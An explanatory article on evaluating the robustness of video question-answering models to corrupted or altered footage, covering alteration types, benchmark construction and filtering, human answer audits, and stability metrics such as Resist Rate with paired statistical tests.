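# Robustness of AI Video Question Answering to Corrupted Evidence

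## What video question answering is and how footage can be altered

Video question answering is the task of answering a question about a video, either in words or by choosing from a list of options. Most systems that do this are video language models, which take a text question and frames sampled from the video, and sometimes its sound or subtitles.

A video question answering system might be given a 60-second clip from a shop camera and asked, "Did the man put the bottle in his bag?" In the clip, a man lifts a bottle from a shelf, opens a shoulder bag, puts the bottle in and walks out of view. The correct answer is yes. Researchers in this field use "evidence" to mean the moments and regions of a video that settle the answer to a question, not the whole recording, as a court would. Here, the evidence is the two seconds in which the bottle goes into the bag.

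The clip may reach the system dark and grainy, with ten seconds missing, or with a caption that contradicts the picture. Researchers make such alterations to test whether a system still responds as it should, and others make them to mislead viewers.

### From recording to answer

A camera that runs at 25 frames per second produces 1,500 frames in a minute, and a video language model usually receives only a small part of them. Choosing those frames is called frame sampling. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of video models, that "No encoder can recover an event from an unsampled frame." Google documents a default of one frame per second for its Gemini models, which gives 60 frames for the shop clip. Academic tests often use fewer. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of false answers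 about video, gave every model 16 evenly spaced frames. For the shop clip, that means one frame every 3.75 seconds, so a two-second action has only a slightly better than even chance of appearing in a sampled frame.

The encoder is a neural network that turns each frame, or each short run of frames, into lists of numbers that describe its content. A smaller module, the connector, converts those numbers into visual tokens, which have the same format as the word fragments that a language model processes. Wu and colleagues write the two steps as $z_{1:L} = P(E_v(x_{1:T}))$, where $x_{1:T}$ are the frames, $E_v$ is the encoder, $P$ is the connector and $z_{1:L}$ are the $L$ resulting tokens. More tokens keep finer detail but require more computation. By Google's figures, the shop clip takes about 6,000 tokens at low resolution and 18,000 at high resolution, including sound. Some research designs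 compress a frame to as few as two tokens. Such compression can erase small objects and brief events, such as a bottle slipping into a bag at the edge of a wide shot.

The language model then joins the visual tokens to the tokens of the question and any subtitles, and produces the answer one token at a time. *MultiToP* (2026), a paper on reducing false answers, writes this as $y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$, where the next answer token $y_t$ depends on the visual tokens $v$, the question tokens $x$ and the answer tokens already produced, $y_{<t}$. The formula does not give the visual tokens priority over the text. If the model has learned from its training data that people who open a bag beside a shelf usually put something in it, it can answer "yes" when asked whether someone did so, even when it makes little use of the frames.

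Google's recent models also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which frames, sound or stretches of transcript to load. Google reports that this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long recordings. However, a faulty transcript could cause errors earlier in the process by directing the model to the wrong minute of the video.

Alterations can enter at each of these points:

| Stage | In the shop clip | Alterations that enter here |
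|---|---|---|
| Recording and storage | The camera films and saves 60 seconds | Darkness, a dirty lens, heavy compression, lost data, cuts, spliced-in footage |
| Frame sampling | 16 or 60 frames go forward | Shuffled or reversed frames, or a gap that skips the decisive moment |
| Encoder and connector | Frames become visual tokens | Adversarial noise: small pixel changes that an attacker computes to mislead the encoder |
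| Accompanying text | Subtitles or a transcript join the input | False captions, speech-recognition errors, subtitles out of step with the picture |
| Question | The user asks about the bottle | A false premise, as in "Why did the man put the bottle back?" |

The categories overlap in practice. Yang and colleagues overlaid their false captions on segments of the video, so misleading text can reach a model through the picture.

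### Three kinds of alteration and the right response to each

An answer-preserving alteration leaves the original answer correct, so a reliable system does not change its answer. Sensor grain, a lower bitrate and a dimmer picture are answer-preserving as long as a person can still see the bottle go into the bag. A caption that reads "The man returns the bottle to the shelf" is also answer-preserving, because the frames still show the bottle going into the bag.

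An answer-changing alteration makes the original answer wrong. If someone replaces the two seconds in which the man puts the bottle in the bag with footage of him setting it back on the shelf, the right answer becomes no. Reversing the frames has a similar effect, since the bottle then comes out of the bag and goes onto the shelf. Answers in such a test are graded against the footage the system receives. An investigator would care mostly about what happened in the shop, which the edit doesn't change, but a fair test can't mark a model wrong for correctly describing the only clip it has.

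After an evidence-removing alteration, the video no longer contains enough information to settle the question. If a grey box covers the bag and the man's hands for the whole minute, the rest of the picture is consistent with him either taking the bottle or putting it back. Wu and colleagues note more generally that video is a partial and lossy record, so different states of the world can produce the same footage. A reliable system either says that the video does not settle the question, which researchers call abstention, or gives a hedged guess. If the alteration were a ten-second gap instead of a box, a reasonable guess might be "probably, since he held the bottle before the gap and his hands are empty after it". A flat "no" is a mistake, but an easy one to make, because footage that fails to show an act looks much like footage in which the act never happened.

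Yang and colleagues divide alterations into two classes, those that preserve the correct answer and those that change it. Their shuffled clips fit the second class imperfectly, because a random order of frames can remove the basis for the old answer without supplying a new one. The benchmark counts any departure from the old answer as a success. Research on text offers a precedent for expecting a system to report missing evidence. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) omits information from the written evidence for a claim and tests whether the model indicates that something is missing. Human annotators judged whether the omitted information mattered. With their judgments, the experiments can detect both when a model keeps its verdict after the supporting text is removed and when it reports a gap after only irrelevant text is removed.

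An operator, meaning one defined procedure for altering a video, can fall into different classes depending on the question and the severity of the alteration. Blacking out the last ten seconds of the shop clip preserves the answer about the bottle but removes the evidence for "Which way did the man turn at the door?" Mild blur also preserves the answer about the bottle, but blur strong enough to merge the bottle with the man's coat removes the evidence for that answer.

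A system can give all of the right responses without detecting that the video has been altered. Tampering detection is a separate task, and a model that succeeds at one may fail at the other. For example, a model can answer correctly about a grainy clip even if it can't distinguish added grain from the effect of a cheap camera. The difference matters with the spliced clip, where "No" is the correct reading of the footage but leaves a shop manager who receives only that answer with a false belief. Detecting the splice or checking where the file came from would help the manager, but a more stable answer would not.

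Accidental damage and deliberate deception also call for different tests. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to common corruptions as an average, $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}[P(f(c(x)) = y)]$. This is how often the classifier $f$ still gives the right label $y$ when the inputs $x$ are altered by corruptions $c$, drawn about as often as they occur in the world. Adversarial robustness is a minimum, $\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$, taken over every change $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$. A shop owner with a dirty lens needs to know the average, but one who fears that a thief can reach the recorder needs something closer to the minimum, which can be low even when the average is high. Intent does not determine the right response, though. Ten seconds of evidence are lost whether the camera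 freezes or a person deletes them, and a forged caption does not change the correct answer.

### How the tests developed

Testing models with graded, artificial damage comes from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, at five severities each to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition. The classifier ResNet-50 had a much lower error rate on clean images than AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), but corruption added about as much error to both. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to video classification with 12 types of corruption, several of which arise only in video, such as packet loss and changes of frame rate. Training on noisy examples, which helps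 image classifiers, made the video classifiers less accurate and less robust.

Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues (2022) added language to robustness testing in *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations*, using 90 visual and 35 textual perturbations. They tested text-to-video retrieval, which means finding the clip that matches a written description, rather than question answering. One model, VideoCLIP, used without further training on the target data, kept about 22% of its retrieval score under noise and about 95% under changes to the timing and order of frames. Schiappa and colleagues concluded that the models attend more to scenes and objects than to motion. Keeping nearly 100% of the score counts as robustness in retrieval, but a model that gave the same answer after the shop clip was reversed would be wrong, because the bottle is now leaving the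 bag. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Test-Time Video-Text Retrieval*, later described this benchmark's corruptions as mainly image artefacts extended frame by frame. That description fits the noise and blur better than the reversed, jumbled and frozen clips.

In *How Good is my Video-LMM?*, Khattak, Naeem and colleagues tested question answering with CVRR-ES, a set of 2,400 open-ended questions on 214 videos. They did not alter the footage, but tested, among other things, whether models resist misleading questions. One question asks what other object was visible before someone moved a mug. There was no other object, but all six models whose answers the paper prints named one. Many open models agreed with false premises. They also tended to complete unfinished actions, for example saying that a man kicked a ball when he had only placed his foot beside it. A model could make the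 same error in the shop when a bottle is held near an open bag. To correct such behaviour, Khattak and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model that, if it finds no evidence of an action in the frames, it can assume the action is absent and answer definitely. This works when the recording is complete and the question has a false premise, but on the clip with the covered bag it would lead the model to an unwarranted "no".

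From 2025, several benchmarks combined question answering with altered footage. *RO-Bench* (2025) argued that existing video tests often relied on noise and corruption alone, and used text-driven editing to create counterfactual videos. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (2026) introduced PVRBench, which simulates bad weather, passing obstructions, sudden changes in light and camera shake. In *GRAPE-Bench* (November 2026), He, Zhang and colleagues compared artificial damage with driving footage recorded in real rain, snow and fog and at night. MiniCPM-V 4.5 did better than the similarly sized Cosmos-Reason2 under all four simulated conditions but worse under all four real ones. Choosing a model by its ranking on simulated damage can therefore lead to the wrong choice for a real camera.

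The term "evidence corruption" comes from INFACT, published in March 2026, where it names one of four test modes. This mode has three operators: injected captions, faulty subtitles that imitate speech-recognition errors, and adversarial noise that imitates an attack. None of them changes the correct answer. INFACT puts blur and compression in a separate mode called visual degradation, and shuffled or reversed frames in another called temporal intervention. It has no operator that hides the object or deletes the seconds of footage needed to answer the question, though many readers would expect "corrupted evidence" to mean just that. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a study of written fact-checking, uses the term more broadly. It includes deleting sentences at random, deleting the sentences most relevant to a claim, editing those sentences misleadingly,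 and swapping sentences for unrelated ones. A model that does badly under "evidence corruption" in that study may no longer have the evidence it needs, whereas in INFACT the images that settle the answer are meant to remain in the video.

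## Choosing the questions and checking that their answers survive

A stability test compares a system's answers before and after the footage is altered, so it works only with questions that the system answers from the footage. If a model answers "yes" to the bottle question from the wording alone, adding blur or a grey box over the bag won't change the answer, and the model will look robust even though it never used the footage.

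Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly on clean video, 40 of them from the wording alone, and heavy blur makes it miss half of the other 60. It still answers 70 correctly and so appears 70% stable, although it kept only 50% of the answers that depended on the footage. If a tester instead reverses the clips so that the correct answers should change, the same 40 questions make the model look worse, because its answers to them stay the same and count as failures to respond to the reversal.

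### How many questions need the video

Some questions can be answered without the video, and researchers measure this by withholding it. In *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025), the open model PLLaVA-34B correctly answered 37.0% of the questions in Video-MME, a widely used four-option benchmark, without any video, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

*Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) ran six such tests on 24,416 questions from 14 benchmarks. Each test withheld something different. A question counted as a shortcut if all three models in the test answered it correctly.

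| Test | What the models received with the question and options | Questions all three solved | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | 2,751 | 11% |
| Audio | A transcript of the speech, where there was any | 1,685 | 7% |
| Narrative | Machine-written captions of eight segments | 6,703 | 27% |
| Centre frame | The middle frame | 5,882 | 24% |
| Shuffling | 128 frames in random order | 8,280 | 34% |
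| Bag of frames | The 32 frames most similar to the question, each compared with the options separately | 4,309 | 18% |

Many questions failed several tests. After removing the questions with shortcuts and making some corrections by hand, Lim and colleagues had 11,332 left, a cut of 54% (a later version of the paper gives 55%). They describe the removed questions as solvable "without visual input or temporal context", but models answered only 11% of the questions from the text alone. A question that models can answer from shuffled frames still requires the picture, so it can be used to test the effect of noise or blur, but not of reversal.

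Luck accounts for part of the 54%. If three models guessed independently among four options, all three would be right on one question in 64 in a single test, and on about 9% of questions at least once in six tests. Lim and colleagues also report that 92.7% of tasks are solvable if only one model has to be correct. That figure means little, because 18 independent guesses, one per model per test, would include a correct one about 99% of the time.

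A question may also depend on the missing information even when a model answers it correctly. When people re-examined the 1,758 questions that only the shuffling test had flagged, they restored 804 because the answer depended on the order of events. The models may have guessed, or worked out the order from the frames, as a person could with pictures of a full glass and an empty one.

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models on 115 benchmarks, sampling up to 300 questions per benchmark. It calls a benchmark broken when a model with restricted input scores within five percentage points of a reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, that receives the full video. Models that received no frames broke 35 benchmarks, and in 17 of those they needed only the answer options, without the question. Some benchmarks break because the reference model itself scores close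 to chance, so a broken benchmark may be too hard or too easy to guess, and in both cases it is of little use for testing stability.

The share of benchmarks that failed before models received any visual input rose from 19% among those released up to 2024 to 34% among those released in 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that language models, which now write or refine many of the questions, leave patterns that other models can exploit. Frame order mattered little in most of the 51 benchmarks where they tested it. With the frames shuffled, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy.

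Whether a question needs the video also depends on the model. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, replaced the video with a black screen and compared each model's answers question by question. Among four models accessed through commercial interfaces, the gain from the real video ranged from 2.5 to 31.5 percentage points. A stability score for the model that gained least would almost entirely measure its response to text.

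However, strict filtering can leave questions that are too hard for testing weaker models. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, scored 51.2% on Lim and colleagues' full collection but 29.2% on the filtered one, where guessing gives about 26%. Most of its remaining correct answers could be lucky guesses, and a lucky guess that changes under blur is not evidence of blur's effect. Stronger models can be tested on harder questions. On the 840 difficult questions that Song and colleagues selected, GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3% with tools for inspecting the video and 18.7% from text alone, while nine open models scored between 9% and 19% with the video.

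### Questions that need several moments

The bottle question depends on one two-second event, whereas "In what order did the man open the bag, pick up the bottle and turn to the door?" depends on three events. A single frame or caption is much less likely to reveal this order, and losing any one of the events can leave it uncertain.

*HERBench* (Ben-Ami, Serussi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which each question is meant to require at least three separate pieces of evidence from different parts of the video. It has 26,806 five-option questions on 336 videos, which last 395 seconds on average. For questions about people, the researchers wrote one description of a person's appearance and another of their behaviour, often taken from distant frames. The question identifies the person by appearance and asks about the behaviour, so a model has to find the same person twice. The researchers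 discarded questions that at least three of four language models answered correctly without the video. Experts then checked a 15% sample to see whether each question needed at least three pieces of evidence and had only one correct answer. People scored 88.8% with the full video and 95.7% with only the relevant frames.

To measure how much evidence a question needs, Ben-Ami and colleagues count the frames a model must receive before it answers correctly. A selection program ranks the frames by relevance, and the measure is

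$$\text{MRFS} = \min\{k : f(q, F_k) = y\},$$

where $F_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked frames, $f$ is the model, $q$ is the question and $y$ is the correct answer. The measure leaves out questions that the model answers with no frames. HERBench averages 5.49 frames, the highest of the ten benchmarks compared, but Video-MME averages 5.31 even though Lim and colleagues removed 75.9% of its questions as shortcuts or faulty items. One explanation is that the measure partly reflects the selection program. If a question needs one frame and the program ranks that frame fifth, the question scores five. The way the questions were built is therefore better evidence for the three-part requirement than the frame count is.

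These questions suit tests that cut or hide footage, as long as the model receives enough frames. If a model received 16 frames from the shop clip, they would show all of three separate two-second events only about 15% of the time, assuming each event's chance of appearing is independent. Most wrong answers would then come from frame sampling, even if the footage were unaltered. The 13 models that Ben-Ami and colleagues tested scored 31% to 42%, against 20% for guessing, mainly because they missed evidence or failed to combine it even when they received the right frames.

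### How Yang and colleagues built INFACT

INFACT has 9,800 questions, each with its own video, in two groups. One group, the faithfulness items, has answers that a person can check against the video, such as the colour of a shirt, how many times a hammer hits the floor, or what happens after someone sits down. Yang and colleagues took these items from the existing benchmarks MVBench, Video-MME and TOMATO, and sorted them into 12 categories.

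Answering factuality items also takes knowledge of the world. Some ask which city a video shows or when people celebrate a festival. Others show a repair or a medical procedure and ask whether the steps are in a logical order. Yang and colleagues made the illogical versions by shuffling the annotated steps of instructional videos. The last group asks whether events obey the laws of physics, and the researchers generated impossible scenes for it with video models such as Sora and Veo 3.

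A group of language models then filtered out questions that were ambiguous or answerable from text alone, and human reviewers checked the rest. When the reviewers found a recurring error, they traced it to its source, such as a question template, and corrected all the affected items together.

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and 12 open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. In a trial on 500 videos, using 2 to 32 frames per video, 16 frames were enough to reach most of the achievable accuracy. This suggests that few of the questions depend on very brief events.

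The text filter seems to have worked. Without video, the models scored between 26% and 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With clean video, they scored between 41% and 78%. PLLaVA-34B scored 37.0% on Video-MME without video, but only 28.7% on INFACT's faithfulness items, some of which come from Video-MME.

Removing the video lowers accuracy much less for weak models. On factuality items, VideoLLaMA2-7B scored 0.407 with the video and 0.272 without it, so up to about two thirds of its correct answers might not depend on the footage. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.752 and 0.305, which puts its upper limit at about 41%. The true shares could be lower, since the averages don't show whether a model got the same questions right both times. Still, if the two models kept the same share of their answers under blur, that would be stronger evidence of robustness for Gemini.

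A text filter also keeps questions that can be answered from a single frame or a shuffled clip. Lim and colleagues removed 66.0% of the questions they tested from MVBench, another of INFACT's sources, mostly through tests other than the blind one. Yang and colleagues therefore use shuffling and reversal only on questions they judged to depend on order.

That subset includes questions about whether the steps of a procedure are in a logical order. If the steps in a video are already scrambled, the correct answer is "no", and it will almost always still be "no" after another shuffle. INFACT gives credit on these questions only when the answer changes, so a model that correctly repeats "no" loses credit unless the subset leaves out the scrambled videos.

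### Whether people still reach the original answer

A question that depends on the video can still fail as a test if the alteration damages the evidence more than the tester intended. Yang and colleagues had human judges check for this with every type of alteration that should preserve the answer.

For each operator, they drew 200 altered items at random. Three annotators who did not know the benchmark's answers independently decided whether each question was still answerable and, if it was, chose an option. Majority votes determined answerability, the share of items that remained answerable, and answer preservation, the share of those answerable items on which the majority chose the original answer. Multiplying the two gives the share of all altered items that kept their original answer.

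| Alteration | Answerability | Answer preservation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Motion blur | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Compression | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Faulty subtitles | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Adversarial noise | 98.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Irrelevant captions | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Misleading captions | 94.0% | 94.5% | 88.8% |

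For misleading captions, human judges found 94.0% of the items answerable and gave the original answer to 94.5% of those, so the original answer survived in 88.8% of all items ($0.940 \times 0.945 = 0.888$). Of all items, the judges found 6% unanswerable and answered another 5% differently. When a model changes its answer on one of these items, the benchmark records a failure that may not be the model's fault. With a sample of 200 items, the 88.8% would be uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

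The 11% may include valid questions as well as broken ones, though, because the audit does not separate two cases. A caption may cover the part of the picture needed to answer the question, which would make the item invalid. Or it may have misled the annotators while the evidence remained visible. In that case, the original answer is still correct, and a model that abandons it has made the same mistake as the annotators.

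The effect on INFACT's overall caption score is small, because only one injected caption in five is misleading and the rest are irrelevant. The weighted average is $0.8 \times 1.000 + 0.2 \times 0.888 = 0.978$, so about 2% of items are in doubt. Gemini 3 Flash, the most stable model under injected captions, lost 8.6% of its correct answers on faithfulness items. Doubtful items could explain roughly a quarter of that loss, and a much smaller share of weaker models' losses. A score for misleading captions alone would need a larger correction.

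The near-perfect agreement on the other operators is a little surprising. INFACT includes questions such as when archaeologists discovered a site, which few annotators could answer from memory, and Yang and colleagues don't say whether they could look things up. People made more mistakes on HERBench's unaltered videos than these annotators made on noisy ones. The audit also leaves out shuffling and reversal, where the annotators would have had to confirm that the original answer had become wrong.

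### Checks to run before the main test

The first check is to run each question with parts of the input missing. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of videos about dementia care, ran GPT-4o on every question with no frames, one frame, shuffled frames and ordered frames. It repeated each condition five times, reordering the answer options each time, and counted a pass only if all five answers were correct. A model guessing among four options would pass about once in a thousand attempts.

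A question that passes with reduced input may still be useful for some alterations:

| Input that is enough for a correct answer | Alterations the question cannot test |
|---|---|
| Question and options only | All of them, since the answer does not depend on the footage |
| Speech transcript | Damage to the picture, if the model still receives the speech |
| One frame | Shuffling, reversal, and cuts that spare that frame |
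| Frames in random order | Shuffling and reversal |

The tester should run these checks on the model under test as well as on a reference model, since Lee's results show how much models differ. Some questions that fail can be revised instead of discarded. *ReXSonoVQA* (2026), a benchmark of ultrasound videos, flags questions that a model answers without the video and revises them, because a phrase may give the answer away or the wrong options may be implausible.

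The second check is to repeat the clean test. When Song and colleagues put the answer options in eight different orders, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its selected answer on 37% of the items in the median benchmark. A tester who reorders the options between the clean and altered runs could mistake that instability for an effect of blur. Keeping the order fixed prevents this, and running the clean version twice shows how often answers change without any alteration. The clean runs also show whether the model's accuracy is far enough above its text-only accuracy to leave a useful number of answers to track through the altered runs.

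Near-duplicate questions can make a sample less varied than its size suggests. Song and colleagues estimated that 200 questions from a typical benchmark are only as varied as 32 distinct ones. Testers should group questions that share a video or a template before they calculate margins of error.

Finally, people who don't know the expected answers should judge a sample of altered clips for each operator and severity, as INFACT's annotators did. They should also judge the unaltered versions, so that an error in the original answer key isn't mistaken for damage from the alteration. If an alteration should change the answer, the judges need to agree on the new answer before anyone marks a model wrong for giving the old one.

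## Measuring how stable the answers are

Running a model on the clean and the altered videos gives two answers to every question. Each question falls into one of four groups: right both times ($a$), right and then wrong ($b$), wrong and then right ($c$), or wrong both times ($d$). Stability scores differ in which of these groups they use.

### Accuracy drop and Resist Rate

The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the altered videos. With $N$ questions in total, it equals

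$$\Delta = \frac{(a+b)-(a+c)}{N} = \frac{b-c}{N}.$$

Yang and colleagues use a different score in INFACT, the Resist Rate (RR), which covers only the questions that the model answered correctly on the clean video:

$$\text{RR} = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

They calculate RR separately for each operator and then average the results within a test mode.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about clips like the one from the shop, first on clean footage and then on blurred footage.

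| | Right on blurred video | Wrong on blurred video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean video | 432 | 168 | 600 |
| Wrong on clean video | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 492 | 508 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 60.0% to 49.2%, a drop of 10.8 percentage points. RR is 432/600, or 0.72, so the model lost 28% of its correct answers. The two figures differ because they have different denominators and because 60 wrong answers became right by chance, offsetting more than a third of the losses. The 28% matters more to a shop manager who relies on a correct answer about the bottle, since gains on other questions don't make up for losing that one.

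A third figure, relative robustness, is easy to confuse with RR. It is altered accuracy divided by clean accuracy, here 492/600, or 0.82. It includes the 60 chance gains, so it is higher than RR.

Large offsetting changes also occur in real tests. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Sui, Li and colleagues tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions about still images, with 19 types of corruption at five severities. On average, 12.0% of all answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by only about 7 points, although the models lost 23% of their originally correct answers. They had selected questions that respond to corruption, so losses on ordinary questions would probably be smaller. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount for Falcon2 and Emu3 (4.0 and 4.1 points), but Falcon2 kept its original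 answer in 73.7% of cases and Emu3 in 79.6%.

RR doesn't reflect how many questions the model originally answered correctly. A model that gets 100 of 1,000 questions right and keeps 90 of those answers has an RR of 0.90, while one that gets 800 right and keeps 640 has an RR of 0.80, yet almost any user would be better off with the second. RR also excludes answers that were wrong from the start, including those the model repeats under every alteration. Nor does it measure loss of confidence. Sui and colleagues found that a model can keep the right answer while shifting probability to the other options.

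### Temporal Sensitivity Score

For shuffled and reversed footage, Yang and colleagues use the Temporal Sensitivity Score (TSS). With the subscript $S$ marking the order-dependent questions, it is

$$\text{TSS} = \frac{b_S}{a_S+b_S}.$$

This is $1-\text{RR}$ on those questions. Giving up a correct answer counts as a failure under blur and as a success under reversal.

TSS does not check whether the new answer is correct. Suppose a model correctly answers that the bottle moved from the shelf into the bag. If the tester reverses the clip and the model answers that the bottle moved from the bag to the floor, the model gets full credit, even though the reversed clip shows the bottle going back to the shelf. A tester could write a new answer key for reversed clips, but many shuffled clips have no new correct answer.

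A model can also get a high TSS by changing its answers whenever the input changes. To check for this, Yang and colleagues also shuffled and reversed the videos for questions that do not depend on order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 20.5% of its correct answers on order-dependent questions and 4.5% on the others. For InternVL3-8B, the figures were 14.0% and 6.0%. The differences, 16 and 8 percentage points, are better estimates of how much each model uses the order of events than its TSS alone.

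### What a model can score without watching

A program that always picks the first option gets about a quarter of four-option questions right and never changes an answer, so its RR is 1 and its TSS is 0. A program that guesses at random each time repeats a correct answer about a quarter of the time, so its RR is about 0.25 and its TSS about 0.75. None of the 14 models tested in INFACT reached that TSS. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.537 on faithfulness items and 0.719 on factuality items. A high RR or TSS is therefore meaningful only if the other is also high.

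Eight of the 12 open models had a TSS of exactly zero on factuality items, under both shuffling and reversal. Yang and colleagues call this temporal inertia, meaning that the models keep their answers after the order that supported them is gone. But the order-dependent factuality questions are about whether the steps of a procedure are in the correct order, and a model that answered "yes" to all of them would also score zero.

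Rotating the answer options exposes this kind of fixed preference. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) asked text models every question once per rotation, so that each option appeared once in each position. A model that always answers "A" then chooses a different option every time and is right in only one rotation. Under DementiaCare-Bench's rule, which counts only the questions answered correctly in every order, that model would score zero.

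Stable answers can still be wrong. Ok and colleagues found that combining a model's answers from two orderings of the options made its answers more stable, partly because the model settled on the same wrong option.

### Sampling error and paired tests

RR is a proportion, so its standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\text{RR}) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{RR}(1-\text{RR})}{a+b}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{600}} \approx 0.018.$$

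The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about ±3.6 percentage points. The denominator is the 600 questions, out of 1,000, that the model answered correctly on clean video. If a weaker model had answered only 300 correctly, the same RR would have a margin of about ±5.1 points.

To test whether the blur lowered accuracy, a tester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at questions whose result changed. In the example there are 228 of these. If blur made no difference to accuracy, about half of them, 114, should have gone each way. Instead, 168 went from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, which gives

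$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{168-60}{\sqrt{228}} \approx 7.2.$$

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a billion tests.

This is a paired test because it compares two results for the same question. Pairing removes much of the uncertainty caused by some questions being harder than others. In the example, the margin on the 10.8-point drop is 2.9 points with pairing and 4.3 points if the tester treats the runs as separate samples. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

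Kotawala also gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the 5% significance level:

$$N^* = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two results for a question. If answers changed as often as in the example, a 1,000-question test could reliably detect a drop of about 4 points, but detecting a drop of 2 points would take about 4,500 questions. Finding no significant drop in a small test is therefore weak evidence that an alteration is harmless.

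The RRs of two models are not directly comparable, because each covers a different set of questions. A model that answers only easy questions correctly may keep those answers more easily. One solution is to compare the models only on questions that both answered correctly on clean video, and to apply McNemar's test to which answers each model kept. The result applies only to those shared questions, which tend to be easier.

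### Running the unaltered test twice

Some answers change even when the video stays the same. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (Al Hamidi, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested two video question answering systems twice on the same 1,283 question–video pairs. Both systems used GPT-4o to choose tools for searching the video, and one had five more tools than the other. The prompts, tools and settings were the same in both runs.

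Between the runs, 20.8% of one system's results and 23.5% of the other's changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Treating the second run as an alteration gives RRs of about 0.87 and 0.78. Many models in INFACT score in that range on videos that Yang and colleagues actually altered.

The ranking of the two systems also reversed. The one with additional tools was 7.3 points more accurate in the first run and 4.1 points less accurate in the second. Both differences were significant by McNemar's test. That test measures only the uncertainty within a run, and the difference between the systems changed by 11.4 points from one run to the next, about nine times the within-run standard error. Al Hamidi and colleagues could not identify the cause. The systems relied on a commercial model and on web searches, and either could have changed between runs.

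These systems work in several steps, so they have more chances to diverge than a model that answers in one pass. Simpler systems also vary. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked small text models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. The models typically answered only 50% to 80% of the questions consistently, even at settings that make their output less random. A stable overall score doesn't guarantee stable answers. *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes three runs on 350 videos in which the overall score barely changed, although the results for many individual videos did.

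INFACT reports no second clean run, so its RRs combine the effect of the alterations with any variation the models would have shown between identical runs. The exact zeros in TSS suggest that eight of the open models gave repeatable answers on at least the procedural questions. There is no similar evidence for GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Flash.

If RR between two clean runs were 0.95 in the blur example, 5 of the 28 points of loss would have occurred without blur, so the blur would account for about 23 points.

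Repeated runs can also make a test more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of uncertainty, the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers to the same question. In paired comparisons between language models, the second was usually larger, and averaging over several runs reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test with one run each. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4. Averaging does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so a small or unrepresentative set remains a problem.

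### Whether clean accuracy predicts stability

Yang and colleagues write that higher accuracy on clean video "does not reliably translate to higher reliability" on altered video. They also report a correlation of 0.978 between the two across their 14 models, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

Yang and colleagues measure reliability by averaging mean RR under evidence corruption, mean RR under visual degradation, and mean TSS. For each score, averaged over faithfulness and factuality items, the table shows the range and the correlation with clean accuracy. They report the correlation of 0.978, and the others can be calculated from their published scores.

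| Score | Range across 14 models | Correlation, all 14 models | Correlation, 12 open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR, evidence corruption | 0.735 to 0.915 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| RR, visual degradation | 0.756 to 0.903 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| TSS | 0.006 to 0.628 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Composite | 0.518 to 0.815 | 0.978 | 0.94 |

TSS varies far more between models than either RR does and accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the composite, so the ranking mostly reflects TSS. The composite also rewards the wrong behaviour, since a program that always picks the first option would score $(1+1+0)/3 = 0.667$, higher than all 12 open models on both faithfulness and factuality items.

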